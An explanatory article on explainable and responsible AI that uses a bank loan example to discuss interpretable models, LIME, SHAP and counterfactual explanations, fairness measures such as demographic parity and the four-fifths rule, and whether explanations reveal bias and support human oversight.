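# Responsible AI and explainable AI: whether explanations reveal bias and keep people in charge of decisions

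## What explainable AI and responsible AI mean

Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods and research that aim to make a model's outputs or workings understandable to a specified audience. Here, a model is a program that has learned from past data how to turn inputs, such as the details on a loan form, into an output, such as a risk score. Responsible AI is the broader set of principles and practices for building and using AI fairly, safely, accountably, transparently and with respect for privacy. Explainability is usually one of its aims, so the two terms often appear together.

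Most early AI systems were simple enough for a person to follow, but deep neural networks are not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) describes these networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and today's largest models are far bigger. Engineers call a model that is too complex to follow a black box. DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped to spread the term XAI through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which it planned in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and academics were also drawing up lists of ethical principles for AI, and much of what is now called responsible AI comes from those lists.

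### One loan application

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will repay it. The model uses income, existing debts, length of employment, postcode and a few dozen other items. The bank lends to applicants whose estimated chance is above a cutoff. It has just refused someone, and four people want different explanations.

The applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. She wants to know what counted against her, whether the bank had its facts right, and what she could change. A short, concrete answer serves her best. *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, gives an example: "If income were $5,000 higher, the loan would be approved." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change in the inputs that would have changed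 the result. She learns nothing from it about the rest of the model, but she may not need to.

The loan officer has to judge whether the score is wrong in this case, using the score, the file and perhaps a conversation with the applicant. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides (Gunning, 2017), lists questions that a user might ask an AI system. Some of them, such as "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?", are the officer's questions more than the applicant's.

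Developers look for faults, such as an error in the data or a pattern that held among past borrowers but will not hold among new ones. They can read code and plots, and they want more detail than anyone else involved could use.

The regulator asks whether the bank has tested the model, knows the model's limits, and refuses some groups more often than others. CFA Institute's report lists traceable documentation and fairness measurements among regulators' needs. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), also raises a concern about financial soundness, because a firm can underprice its risks without noticing when nobody understands its model.

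Official definitions of explainability differ along the same lines, as several collected by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues show. US regulatory agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks for easy-to-follow information that lets people affected by an outcome understand how it came about. Britain's bank supervisor defines it as the extent to which a person can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank could therefore meet the US definition with a long technical document that doesn't meet the other two.

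Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an AI system as explainable to a particular audience if its details or reasons make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. A claim that a system is explainable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the audience. They apply this even to logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, which an analyst can read directly but a layperson may need help to understand.

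### Readable models and explanations after the fact

One way a bank can explain its decisions is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly. The classic example is a points score. The bank adds points for five years in the same job, subtracts points for a missed payment, and lends to anyone who reaches the pass mark. Anyone with the points table can recompute the result by hand.

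Whether a person can understand a model depends as much on its size as on its type. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model "simulatable" if a person can work through it in their head, and they exclude a rule list with too many rules, even if each rule is simple. The inputs also have to make sense. A table that awards nine points for "composite index 7" is easy to add up, but it explains nothing to a reader who doesn't know what the index measures. Baker and Xiang (2023) make a similar point about size in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*. A single decision tree, which works like a flowchart, is easy to read, but a random forest combines many trees, and its builders often have to explain it afterwards.

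A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The counterfactual about the extra $5,000 is one kind. Another is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered the output, typically by working out how the score changes as inputs vary. The applicant's report might show that her debts took 30 points off her score and her postcode took off 12. A third kind is a simple model that imitates the complicated one.

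With all of these, the explanation is separate from the model and may not match what the model does. How closely it matches is called fidelity. A points table doesn't have this problem, because the table is the model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, at 70.6% of respondents, and 23.5% said they had either not evaluated fidelity or had assumed it. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more willing to answer.

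Researchers use the term XAI in different senses. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve it for post hoc methods and treat interpretable models as the alternative, as does *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). Baker and Xiang count both as explainable AI, and *GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, has a branch for each. The broad sense is more useful for asking what explanations can do, because someone who reads an interpretable model's points table also gets an explanation.

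Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as this refusal, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves in general. *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, makes the same distinction between "understanding a particular decision" and "understanding an AI model". The applicant mostly wants a local explanation, and the regulator mostly wants a global one.

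Neither can replace the other. Baker and Xiang describe a common global chart, the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as an analyst varies one input. If raising that input helps half the applicants and hurts the other half, the effects cancel and the chart shows a flat line, as though the input had no effect. The average can therefore hide unfair treatment of a group.

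### What responsible AI asks for

Responsible AI has no single agreed list of aims, but Baker and Xiang reviewed frameworks from academia, industry and governments and found six that recur: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. In the bank's case, fairness means the model does not put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. Robustness means the score does not change sharply because of a trivial change in the form. Transparency means people can find out that the bank uses a model and roughly how it works, and accountability means an identifiable person is responsible for the refusal. Privacy covers what the bank collects and reveals about its customers, while safety concerns the harm the system could do to them or to others.

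Lists of responsible AI principles sometimes include explainability as a separate item and sometimes put it under transparency. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues name it alongside fairness, accountability and privacy. CFA Institute Research Foundation's *AI in Asset Management* takes its list from a 2019 paper by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena. That list also includes justice and nonmaleficence (not doing harm), and comes with a warning that interpretations vary considerably between cultures and fields.

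These aims can conflict. CFA Institute notes in its report that a detailed explanation of a credit decision can reveal personal or financial data. Achieving one aim also doesn't guarantee achieving another. For example, a bank could publish its whole points table and still have nobody on staff assigned to hear complaints.

### Bias, and one way to measure it

In this setting, bias means disadvantage to a group, though statisticians use the word more widely for any systematic error. Discrimination law restricts treating people differently based on certain characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, which are called protected attributes. Direct bias comes from using the protected attribute itself, as when a model lowers a person's score for being a woman. Indirect bias comes from other inputs that differ between groups. Many of these are proxies, meaning they are correlated with a protected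 attribute. CFA Institute gives the examples of zip codes, which can stand in for ethnicity or social class, and purchasing history, which can stand in for sex or ethnicity.

A bank therefore cannot remove bias just by deleting the ethnicity column. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls that approach naive because proxies in the remaining data contain the same information. But a gap between groups is not always a fault in the model. Ferrara describes a model whose output is correlated with gender only because gender is correlated with education, which matters for the task. Income raises the same difficulty in lending.

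US law has a loosely similar pair of terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that disparate treatment depends on an intention to discriminate, whereas a neutral-looking policy can have a disparate impact unintentionally.

An outcome test checks for bias by comparing decisions or errors across groups without asking how the model reached them. The simplest standard for such a test is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

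P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The vertical bar means "given membership of". Since the two rates are almost never exactly equal, analysts often report the lower rate divided by the higher, so that 1 means parity. Say the bank approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B:

0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

Equalized odds, or equal error rates, requires a bank to approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and the same share of each group among people who would default. When the groups repay at different rates, a bank can meet this standard and still miss demographic parity. It can also reach demographic parity while rejecting many more applicants who would repay from one group than from the other.

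The bank's ratio of 0.67 falls short of the four-fifths rule, the usual benchmark in the United States. The rule comes from 1978 hiring guidelines that are still in force (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, 2024). Under these guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. The bank could meet the rule by approving 48% of group B, or by cutting approvals in group A to 50%, which would help nobody in group B.

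The guidelines treat the rule as only a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are very small. With five applicants in each group, rates of 60% and 40% mean three approvals and two, so one more approval in group B would close the gap. With a thousand in each group, the same rates mean 600 approvals and 400, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Ferrara objects to fixed thresholds because they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real differences between large ones.

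The guidelines govern employment, not lending, so a bank that uses the 0.8 figure is applying a benchmark from employment. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave in place the statute behind the guidelines, which has its own provisions on disparate impact.

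### Two meanings of "autonomous decision-making"

The word "autonomous" can describe a machine that decides without a person. The Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a page about the DARPA programme, uses it this way for systems that "perceive, learn, decide, and act on their own". A bank's software is autonomous in this sense if it refuses an application with no employee involved.

In ethics the phrase more often describes a person deciding for themselves, for reasons they can examine and accept or reject. The loan officer does this when he weighs the score against the file and is free to approve or refuse the loan. The applicant does so when she chooses whether to contest the refusal, pay down her debts or try another bank, and she chooses better if she knows why the bank turned her down.

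Reducing a machine's autonomy does not necessarily give a person more. If the bank requires an officer to sign every refusal, and the officer signs whatever the score suggests, a person formally makes each decision but very little changes in practice. This tendency to accept a machine's advice when one should have questioned it is called automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Human oversight, the arrangements that let a person monitor, question, override or stop an AI system, has to deal with both.

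### Two promises made for explanations

One promise of explainable AI is that explanations reveal bias. From the ratio of 0.67, the bank can see that group B does worse, but not why. The model might be using ethnicity directly, it might be using postcode, or group B might have lower incomes this year. On this view, an explanation that showed the weight on each input would let the bank distinguish those cases and see what to fix. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put detecting and correcting bias first among their reasons for building interpretability into a model.

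Explanations are also meant to keep people in charge of decisions. An officer who can see why the score is low can judge whether the reason is sound, and so remains the person who decides. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, describe the goal as systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. Appropriate trust includes distrusting the model when it is wrong, so an explanation that merely made officers more comfortable with every score would not meet this goal.

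Both promises depend on people as well as methods. Somebody has to notice the postcode on the chart, know that it correlates with ethnicity in that city, and have the authority to act on it. Researchers test how people use explanations much less often than they test the methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and its answers agreed with their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. About 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate whether explanations were faithful to the model, while only 11% included a study with users.

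## Is explainability a part of responsible AI or its foundation?

Explanations are meant to lead to fairer treatment and better human judgement. Researchers disagree about how far the rest of responsible AI depends on explainability. Most lists of principles include it as one aim among several, but Baker and Xiang argue that all the others depend on it. If they are right, a bank with a limited budget should pay for explainability first, and can fund fairness tests and complaints staff once someone can explain the model.

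### One aim among several

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe responsible AI as a set of principles that an organisation has to meet together, and they state that XAI "does not suffice on its own". They advise that a company needs principles, staff training, a questionnaire about a system's likely impact, tools that help staff answer the questionnaire and fix problems, and a clear assignment of responsibility. Explanation methods are only some of the tools, along with software for measuring fairness.

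They also cite a survey of 32 published sets of AI principles, in which 26 of the 28 sets that include explainability also discuss fairness. They take this as a sign that explainability and fairness are intertwined, but the count shows only that organisations tend to mention both.

The main official frameworks also treat explainability as one item on a list, though they put it in different places. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, sets seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Explanation comes under transparency, along with traceability and telling people they are dealing with a machine. The group turned the requirements into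 a self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles, and the third covers both transparency and explainability. The OECD last revised the text in May 2024, and 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, endorse the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The current text says organisations that build or run AI should give plain information about the factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". This condition suggests that explainability is not the foundation for the other principles. The 2024 revision also moved traceability to the accountability principle, whereas the EU group keeps it under transparency, so the division between principles depends partly on drafting choices.

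Unlike the other two, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates explainability from accountability and transparency. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's risk management framework, lists "explainable and interpretable" and "accountable and transparent" as two of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change.

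None of these lists presents explainability as the foundation for the other items, but this is only weak evidence against the foundation view. Committees wrote the lists to state what a system should achieve, and a list of goals can omit how those goals depend on each other.

### The argument that everything else rests on it

Diagrams of responsible AI usually show explainability as one of its pillars. Baker and Xiang instead make it the base that supports the six aims they found in existing frameworks. They conclude that "it would not be possible for RAI [responsible AI] to exist without it". They treat transparency as the clearest case, since explanations are meant to make a model understandable. For the other five aims they rely on published studies, and the support varies considerably.

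On fairness, they rely on the promise that explanations reveal bias, since developers have to find a bias before they can correct it. In one study they reviewed, researchers trained models to predict whether young offenders would reoffend. Some models used fixed characteristics such as sex and nationality, some used changeable ones such as school performance, and some used both. The researchers then applied LIME, a method that explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of the case. The models that had access to fixed characteristics relied on them.

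Baker and Xiang call the LIME explanations essential in revealing the bias. But the same researchers compared errors across groups and found that models with the fixed characteristics were more likely to wrongly label men and foreigners as future reoffenders. That comparison revealed the harm without any explanation. LIME added a probable reason, which helps someone decide what to change.

Robustness has a more direct link to explanation, because one kind of explanation doubles as a measurement. One group of researchers proposed averaging, over many inputs, the size of the change that a counterfactual describes:

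robustness score = average of d(x, x′)

Here x is an input, x′ is its counterfactual, and d is the distance between them. If an extra $50 of income would reverse a typical refusal, the bank's model is more fragile than one that needs an extra $5,000. In another study from the review, however, robustness improved explainability. Researchers trained image models to withstand deliberately misleading inputs, and the heatmaps showing what those models relied on were closer to the intended regions than the heatmaps of ordinary models. The same kind of evidence could therefore support calling robustness the foundation.

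A collision is the best example of how explanations can support accountability. If a self-driving car changes lanes to avoid one car and hits another, a court needs to know why. Explanation methods can help to establish what caused the manoeuvre, and therefore who is liable. The general argument that accountability requires explanation depends on how one defines accountability. Baker and Xiang define it as ensuring that a model can justify its decisions, which makes explanation part of accountability by definition. They also report that the government frameworks they examined from the United States, China, India, Japan and Australia hold people accountable for AI systems. To be accountable in that sense, the bank needs a named manager, good records and a way to appeal, none of which an explanation of the model provides.

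One of the safety studies compared three models that read traffic signs through cameras with broken lenses, ice or dead pixels. The performance test identified the safer model, which coped best with most of the faults. LIME heatmaps then suggested a possible reason, which was that it used a larger part of each image, so a defect was less likely to hide everything it relied on. Explanation has a stronger role in another case from these studies, in which doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator. A model with a good average score can still be wrong about a particular patient, and seeing which measurements drove the prediction gives the doctor something to check.

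Privacy is the weakest of the five, and Baker and Xiang concede that explanation supports it only indirectly. They cite projects in which hospitals trained a shared model without pooling patients' records, and others in which researchers added noise to the data to hide individuals. Explanations still worked under these protections, which shows that a developer can have both, but not that privacy depends on explanation. Baker and Xiang also note that attacks that reconstruct training images or copy a model succeed slightly more often when the attacker has the explanations. In a short critical paper, *Beyond XAI*, Pi (2023) reports that noise-based protection can make explanations harder to interpret, though training across separate sites often helps.

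A literature review can show that explanations have helped with each aim in some cases, but the claim that responsible AI is impossible without them needs other evidence. A review of studies that used explanations leaves out systems whose builders met the same aims by other means, and those systems would refute the claim. Baker and Xiang acknowledge other gaps. Most of the work they found addresses a single aim, the proposed measures of fairness and robustness lack wide validation, and user studies are scarce here too.

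### Before and after the result

IBM's popular account, *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026), distinguishes explainable AI from responsible AI by when each applies. In this account, explainable AI looks at results after a system has computed them, whereas responsible AI comes in at the planning stage. The page also describes explainable AI as a key requirement for implementing responsible AI, so IBM still treats explainability as a part of responsible AI.

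The division fits a common case, in which the bank refuses an applicant and then lists the inputs that counted against her, so the explanation comes after the result. It doesn't fit an interpretable model such as a points score, because the bank chooses the score at the planning stage and anyone can read the table before the first customer applies. Developers also use explanations during training. In a malware study that Baker and Xiang describe, researchers fed feature attributions back into the training data and improved the final model's accuracy on new cases.

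Responsible AI continues long after the planning stage. The OECD principles call for ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm, and the EU group's accountability requirement includes redress for people a system has harmed. IBM itself recommends monitoring a running model for bias and for drift, the decline in performance when new data stop resembling the training data. The timing of an activity is therefore a poor way to tell whether it belongs to responsible AI or explainable AI.

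### The critics' reply

Pi accepts that explainability is crucial but calls it one facet of a broader problem, and objects that researchers have not established how it connects to the other facets. One example is contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. Many scholars think a challenge requires an explanation, since the applicant cannot dispute a debt she doesn't know the bank counted, but there is no agreement on what the explanation must contain. Someone also has to decide what she may contest, who reviews the decision and who answers for it, which no explanation method does. Pi adds that readers' needs can conflict, because an explanation short enough for a customer may leave out what an engineer needs to find a fault.

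The most systematic reply concerns only fairness. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed what researchers had claimed explanations could do for fairness, and on what grounds. They searched databases for work from 2016 to September 2022 and narrowed 1,003 records to 122 relevant articles, then followed citations from those to reach a total of 175. They grouped the claims in these articles into seven types. Several of these types refer to formal fairness, meaning a mathematical standard such as demographic parity.

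| What explanations are said to do | What it would mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Help to achieve fairness, of no stated kind | The bank explains its refusals, so its lending is fairer |
| Let people report on formal fairness | An auditor reads the weight on ethnicity and reports whether the model is fair |
| Let people analyse the sources of formal unfairness | An analyst traces the gap between groups to postcode |
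| Let people reduce formal unfairness | A developer removes postcode and retrains the model |
| Inform people's judgement of fairness | The applicant sees the reasons and decides whether they are acceptable |
| Improve people's perception of fairness | The applicant feels that the bank treated her fairly |
| Let people apply their own idea of fairness | The loan officer overrides a score he considers unjust |

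These claims need different evidence. The applicant could feel cheated even if the analyst is right about postcode, or feel well treated by a bank that discriminates against her. Deck and colleagues therefore doubt that improving perceptions of fairness is worth pursuing for its own sake, and would prefer people to see a system as fair only when it is. In one study they cite, people's sense of fairness depended mainly on whether the outcome favoured them.

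They object that the first claim is vague, because some articles describe explanation as a precondition of fairness and others as a guarantee of it. Their example of a guarantee comes from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who write in a list of goals that explainability can be considered "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness". That is hard to reconcile with the same paper's later, more deliberate statement that explanation is not enough. The later statement is the better guide to what the paper argues, because the quoted sentence introduces a summary of what other researchers hope for.

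The more specific claims have other weaknesses. Many articles treat any use of a protected attribute as unfair without explaining why it would be wrong in the particular case. Deck and colleagues give the example of college admission tests, where students who can afford coaching and repeat attempts may score higher than equally promising students who cannot. The same score can then mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account may treat people more fairly than one that ignores it. Deck and colleagues also argue that popular attribution methods often cannot support the conclusions people draw from them, which is a reason to test outcomes.

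Deck and colleagues' survey examined what researchers claimed, so it does not show how often explanations have made a system fairer. It also ended before Baker and Xiang published, and it does not address their arguments about robustness and safety. Its practical advice still applies to them. Deck and colleagues want anyone who claims that explanations support fairness to state which method they mean, which kind of fairness, how the method leads to it, and who benefits. "XAI supports fairness" specifies none of these, while "A feature attribution lets a developer see that this credit model uses sex directly" is specific enough to test.

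### Aim, means and condition

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing four ways explanation can relate to responsible AI. It can be an aim in itself, a means to other aims, necessary for them, or sufficient for them.

Explanation can be seen as an aim in itself because the bank may owe the applicant a reason even if the refusal was correct and the reason changes nothing. Researchers on fairness at work have a related idea, informational fairness, which is how well an organisation explains its process and decisions to the people affected. Deck and colleagues count this as a kind of fairness, and if they are right, explaining a decision is part of treating someone fairly. The OECD and NIST lists are consistent with this view, since both name explainability as a goal.

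Most of the examples in Baker and Xiang's review support explanation as a means of achieving responsible AI. They provide less evidence about whether it is the best means available. In the traffic-sign study, a developer with time for only one of the two analyses should have chosen the performance test.

The foundation view requires explainability to be necessary for responsible AI, and a simple case counts against that. Suppose the bank buys its model from a supplier who reveals nothing about how it works. The bank can still compare approval rates and find the ratio of 0.67. It can also narrow some gaps without looking inside the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a technique that adjusts the cutoff for each group to bring error rates closer together and leaves the data and the model unchanged. The law may not allow separate cutoffs, but the technique needs no explanation of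 the model.

A defender of Baker and Xiang could answer that this covers only fairness of outcomes. If fairness also requires a fair process, such as one that never uses ethnicity, then equal approval rates don't show that the model is fair, and someone has to find out what it responds to. This answer is right that one conception of fairness requires some insight into the model, and contestability may need something similar. But it doesn't extend to privacy, since the bank can restrict access to its records whether or not anyone understands the score, and detecting unequal outcomes still doesn't require an explanation.

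Hardly anyone explicitly argues that explanation is enough to make AI responsible. If a bank published a points table that deducted 20 points for living in a particular district, every applicant could follow the arithmetic, but residents of that district could still have good grounds to call the deduction unjust. Baker and Xiang don't claim that explanation is enough either. They cite another review's finding that transparency can support accountability but doesn't guarantee it. The two camps agree on this, but still dispute whether explanation is necessary.

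### Uses outside responsible AI

Much of the work on explanation has no connection with responsibility, so even calling explainability a part of responsible AI needs qualification. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted the papers they reviewed by purpose, with some papers under several headings. They list 14 under fairness and one under privacy, compared with 50 under transferability (understanding a model well enough to improve it or reuse it on another problem) and over a hundred under informativeness (mostly finding out what relationships a model has learned). Those figures date from 2019, and work on fairness has grown since.

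Debugging is the most familiar of these uses. If a model predicts equipment failures badly, an engineer may use feature attribution to discover that it relies on a faulty sensor. Fixing the problem saves the company money but may have no bearing on anyone's rights.

Scientists use the same methods to learn about the world. Baker and Xiang mention applications such as soil mapping and the search for biomarkers, which are biological signs of a disease. A common technique in such work is permutation importance, in which the researcher shuffles one input's values across cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the input carries information worth investigating. The technique can mislead when two inputs are closely correlated, because the model can still use one when the researcher shuffles the other. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also warn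 that a model learns correlations, so an explanation can suggest a cause for scientists to test but cannot prove one.

Explanations can also be used irresponsibly. Knowing what would change a model's output helps an attacker fool it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that explanation methods can make such attacks more effective or expose confidential details of the model.

Responsible AI includes duties that have little to do with explaining a model. The European Commission's page on the guidelines lists environmental sustainability and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include protection for people who raise concerns about a system. A bank can protect an employee who reports a problem even if the bank doesn't know how its model weighs income against debt.

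## The case that explanations reveal bias

An outcome figure such as the bank's ratio of 0.67 doesn't show what in the model produces the gap, which applicants lose a loan because of it, or what to change. People who expect explanations to expose discrimination start from this missing information. Deck and colleagues found a similar intuition behind many of the articles they surveyed, that comparing outcomes can miss the mechanism that produces them.

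In a simple example, two groups of equal size apply for loans, and the underlying scores in each group are spread evenly from 50 to 100. The lender approves anyone whose final score is at least 70, but its model subtracts 10 points from everyone in group B. Applicants in group A therefore need an underlying score of at least 70, which 60% of them have. Applicants in group B need at least 80, which only 40% have, so the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's is again 0.67.

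For example, an applicant from group B has an underlying score of 78, but a 10-point deduction lowers her final score to 68 and the lender refuses her. An applicant from group A with the same underlying score gets the loan. Three widely used explanation methods can each detect the deduction.

### Three ways to explain one refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it on new cases. It works in five steps:

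1. Describe the case in parts a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing some of those parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results, using only a handful of parts, and report the weights.

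Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model to be explained, L is the mismatch between g and f, π is the weighting that makes nearby copies count most, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The result holds only near the case in question. For the lender's applicant, the altered copies would include some that change her group. Those would differ by 10 points, and LIME would put a weight of about −10 on membership of group B.

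SHAP borrows from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes when input i is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order.

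The shares add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the output does this while also giving absent inputs nothing and never lowering an input's share when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so analysts usually approximate it.

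For a model that is just a weighted sum, and whose inputs are independent of each other, the formula shrinks to a weight times the distance from the average:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

The lender's model is of this kind. Code group membership as 0 for A and 1 for B. The groups are equal in size, so the average is 0.5, and the weight is −10:

Applicant from A: −10 × (0 − 0.5) = +5

Applicant from B: −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5

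The average underlying score is 75, so a score of 78 contributes +3 for either applicant. The average final score is 70. The explanation of the refused applicant's score is therefore 70 + 3 − 5 = 68, and her counterpart's is 70 + 3 + 5 = 78. Her explanation shows the direct bias as a 5-point deduction for belonging to group B. Readers need to know that SHAP compares each applicant with the average of both groups to see that the full penalty is 10 points, the difference between −5 and +5.

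Counterfactual explanations skip the division of credit and look for a change that would reverse the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the search a precise form. The method leaves the model fixed and varies the applicant's details x until they become a nearby set x′ with the desired output y′, by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the real applicant. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the desired one. The recommended distance d adds up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This favours answers that change only one or two inputs.

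The paper's test case was a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Though small, it still had 941 weights, too many to read. The researchers searched for the smallest change to each of five students' data that would produce an average prediction. The first results included impossible values for race, such as fractions and negative numbers, so the researchers restricted race to the two codes in the data. The search then raised the exam score and changed race to white for both Black students, but changed only the exam score for the three white students.

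The white students' results came from the same model but did not show that race mattered, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not proof that the model ignores race. One that changes race is evidence that the model uses race for that person. The applicant refused by the lender would have been approved with an underlying score of 80 or as a member of group A. If the lender told her only about the score, it would conceal the deduction. According to the same paper, large-scale statistics are likely to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

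### What approval rates cannot separate

Two variations on the lender example show why approval rates alone can mislead. Both keep group A's scores and the cutoff the same. In the first, the model makes no deduction, but group B's underlying scores run from 40 to 90. In the second, the model still makes the deduction, but group B's underlying scores run from 60 to 110.

| Lender | Approvals, A and B | Ratio | SHAP attribution to membership, A and B |
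|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts 10 points, equal underlying scores | 60%, 40% | 0.67 | +5, −5 |
| No deduction, B scores 10 points lower | 60%, 40% | 0.67 | 0, 0 |
| Deducts 10 points, B scores 10 points higher | 60%, 60% | 1.00 | +5, −5 |

The first two lenders have identical approval rates but need different remedies. One should delete the deduction, while the other should ask why group B's underlying scores are lower and whether those scores measure the ability to repay. The third lender passes the outcome test perfectly even though it penalises every member of group B. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) makes the general point that approval rates can match even when a model treats the groups differently. It proposes using explanations to measure equal treatment by comparing how the model responds to the unprotected inputs of people in each group.

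Explanations of individual cases also show who was harmed. The first lender takes 10 points from everyone in group B, but the deduction changes the decision only for those with underlying scores from 70 up to 80. These people make up a fifth of the group, and the lender might owe them a second look.

All of this depends on someone recognising what the attribution means. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, tried four explanation tools on the COMPAS data, a set of 6,167 records used to predict reoffending that is a standard example of racial bias. All four could identify influential inputs. In a logistic regression, being under 25 and being African American raised the chance of a "high risk" label the most. But none of the tools let a user mark an input as sensitive and examine its effect, and only one included a measure of fairness. The comparison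 recorded which functions each tool had, not how well they worked. The lender is also the easiest case, because its model uses group membership openly. If a model relied on a proxy instead, the explanation could show no attribution to group membership.

### Asthma, watermarks and snow

Part of the reputation of explanations comes from a few early cases. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, and that a less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

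Asthma patients with pneumonia died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay out of hospital would have endangered them. The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. They could have corrected that error, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

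Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the same problem, using data on 14,199 patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but this time an expert could delete or redraw that part of the model. The researchers suspected that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked protective for the same reason. Both times, people found the asthma pattern in a model they could read directly, so the finding is weaker evidence for methods such as LIME and SHAP.

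The best-known image case does involve explanation after the fact. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that it recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails, and that explaining a single test image can expose such a fault. Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, correct answers gave no indication of how either the horse or the classifier produced them.

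Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a faulty classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

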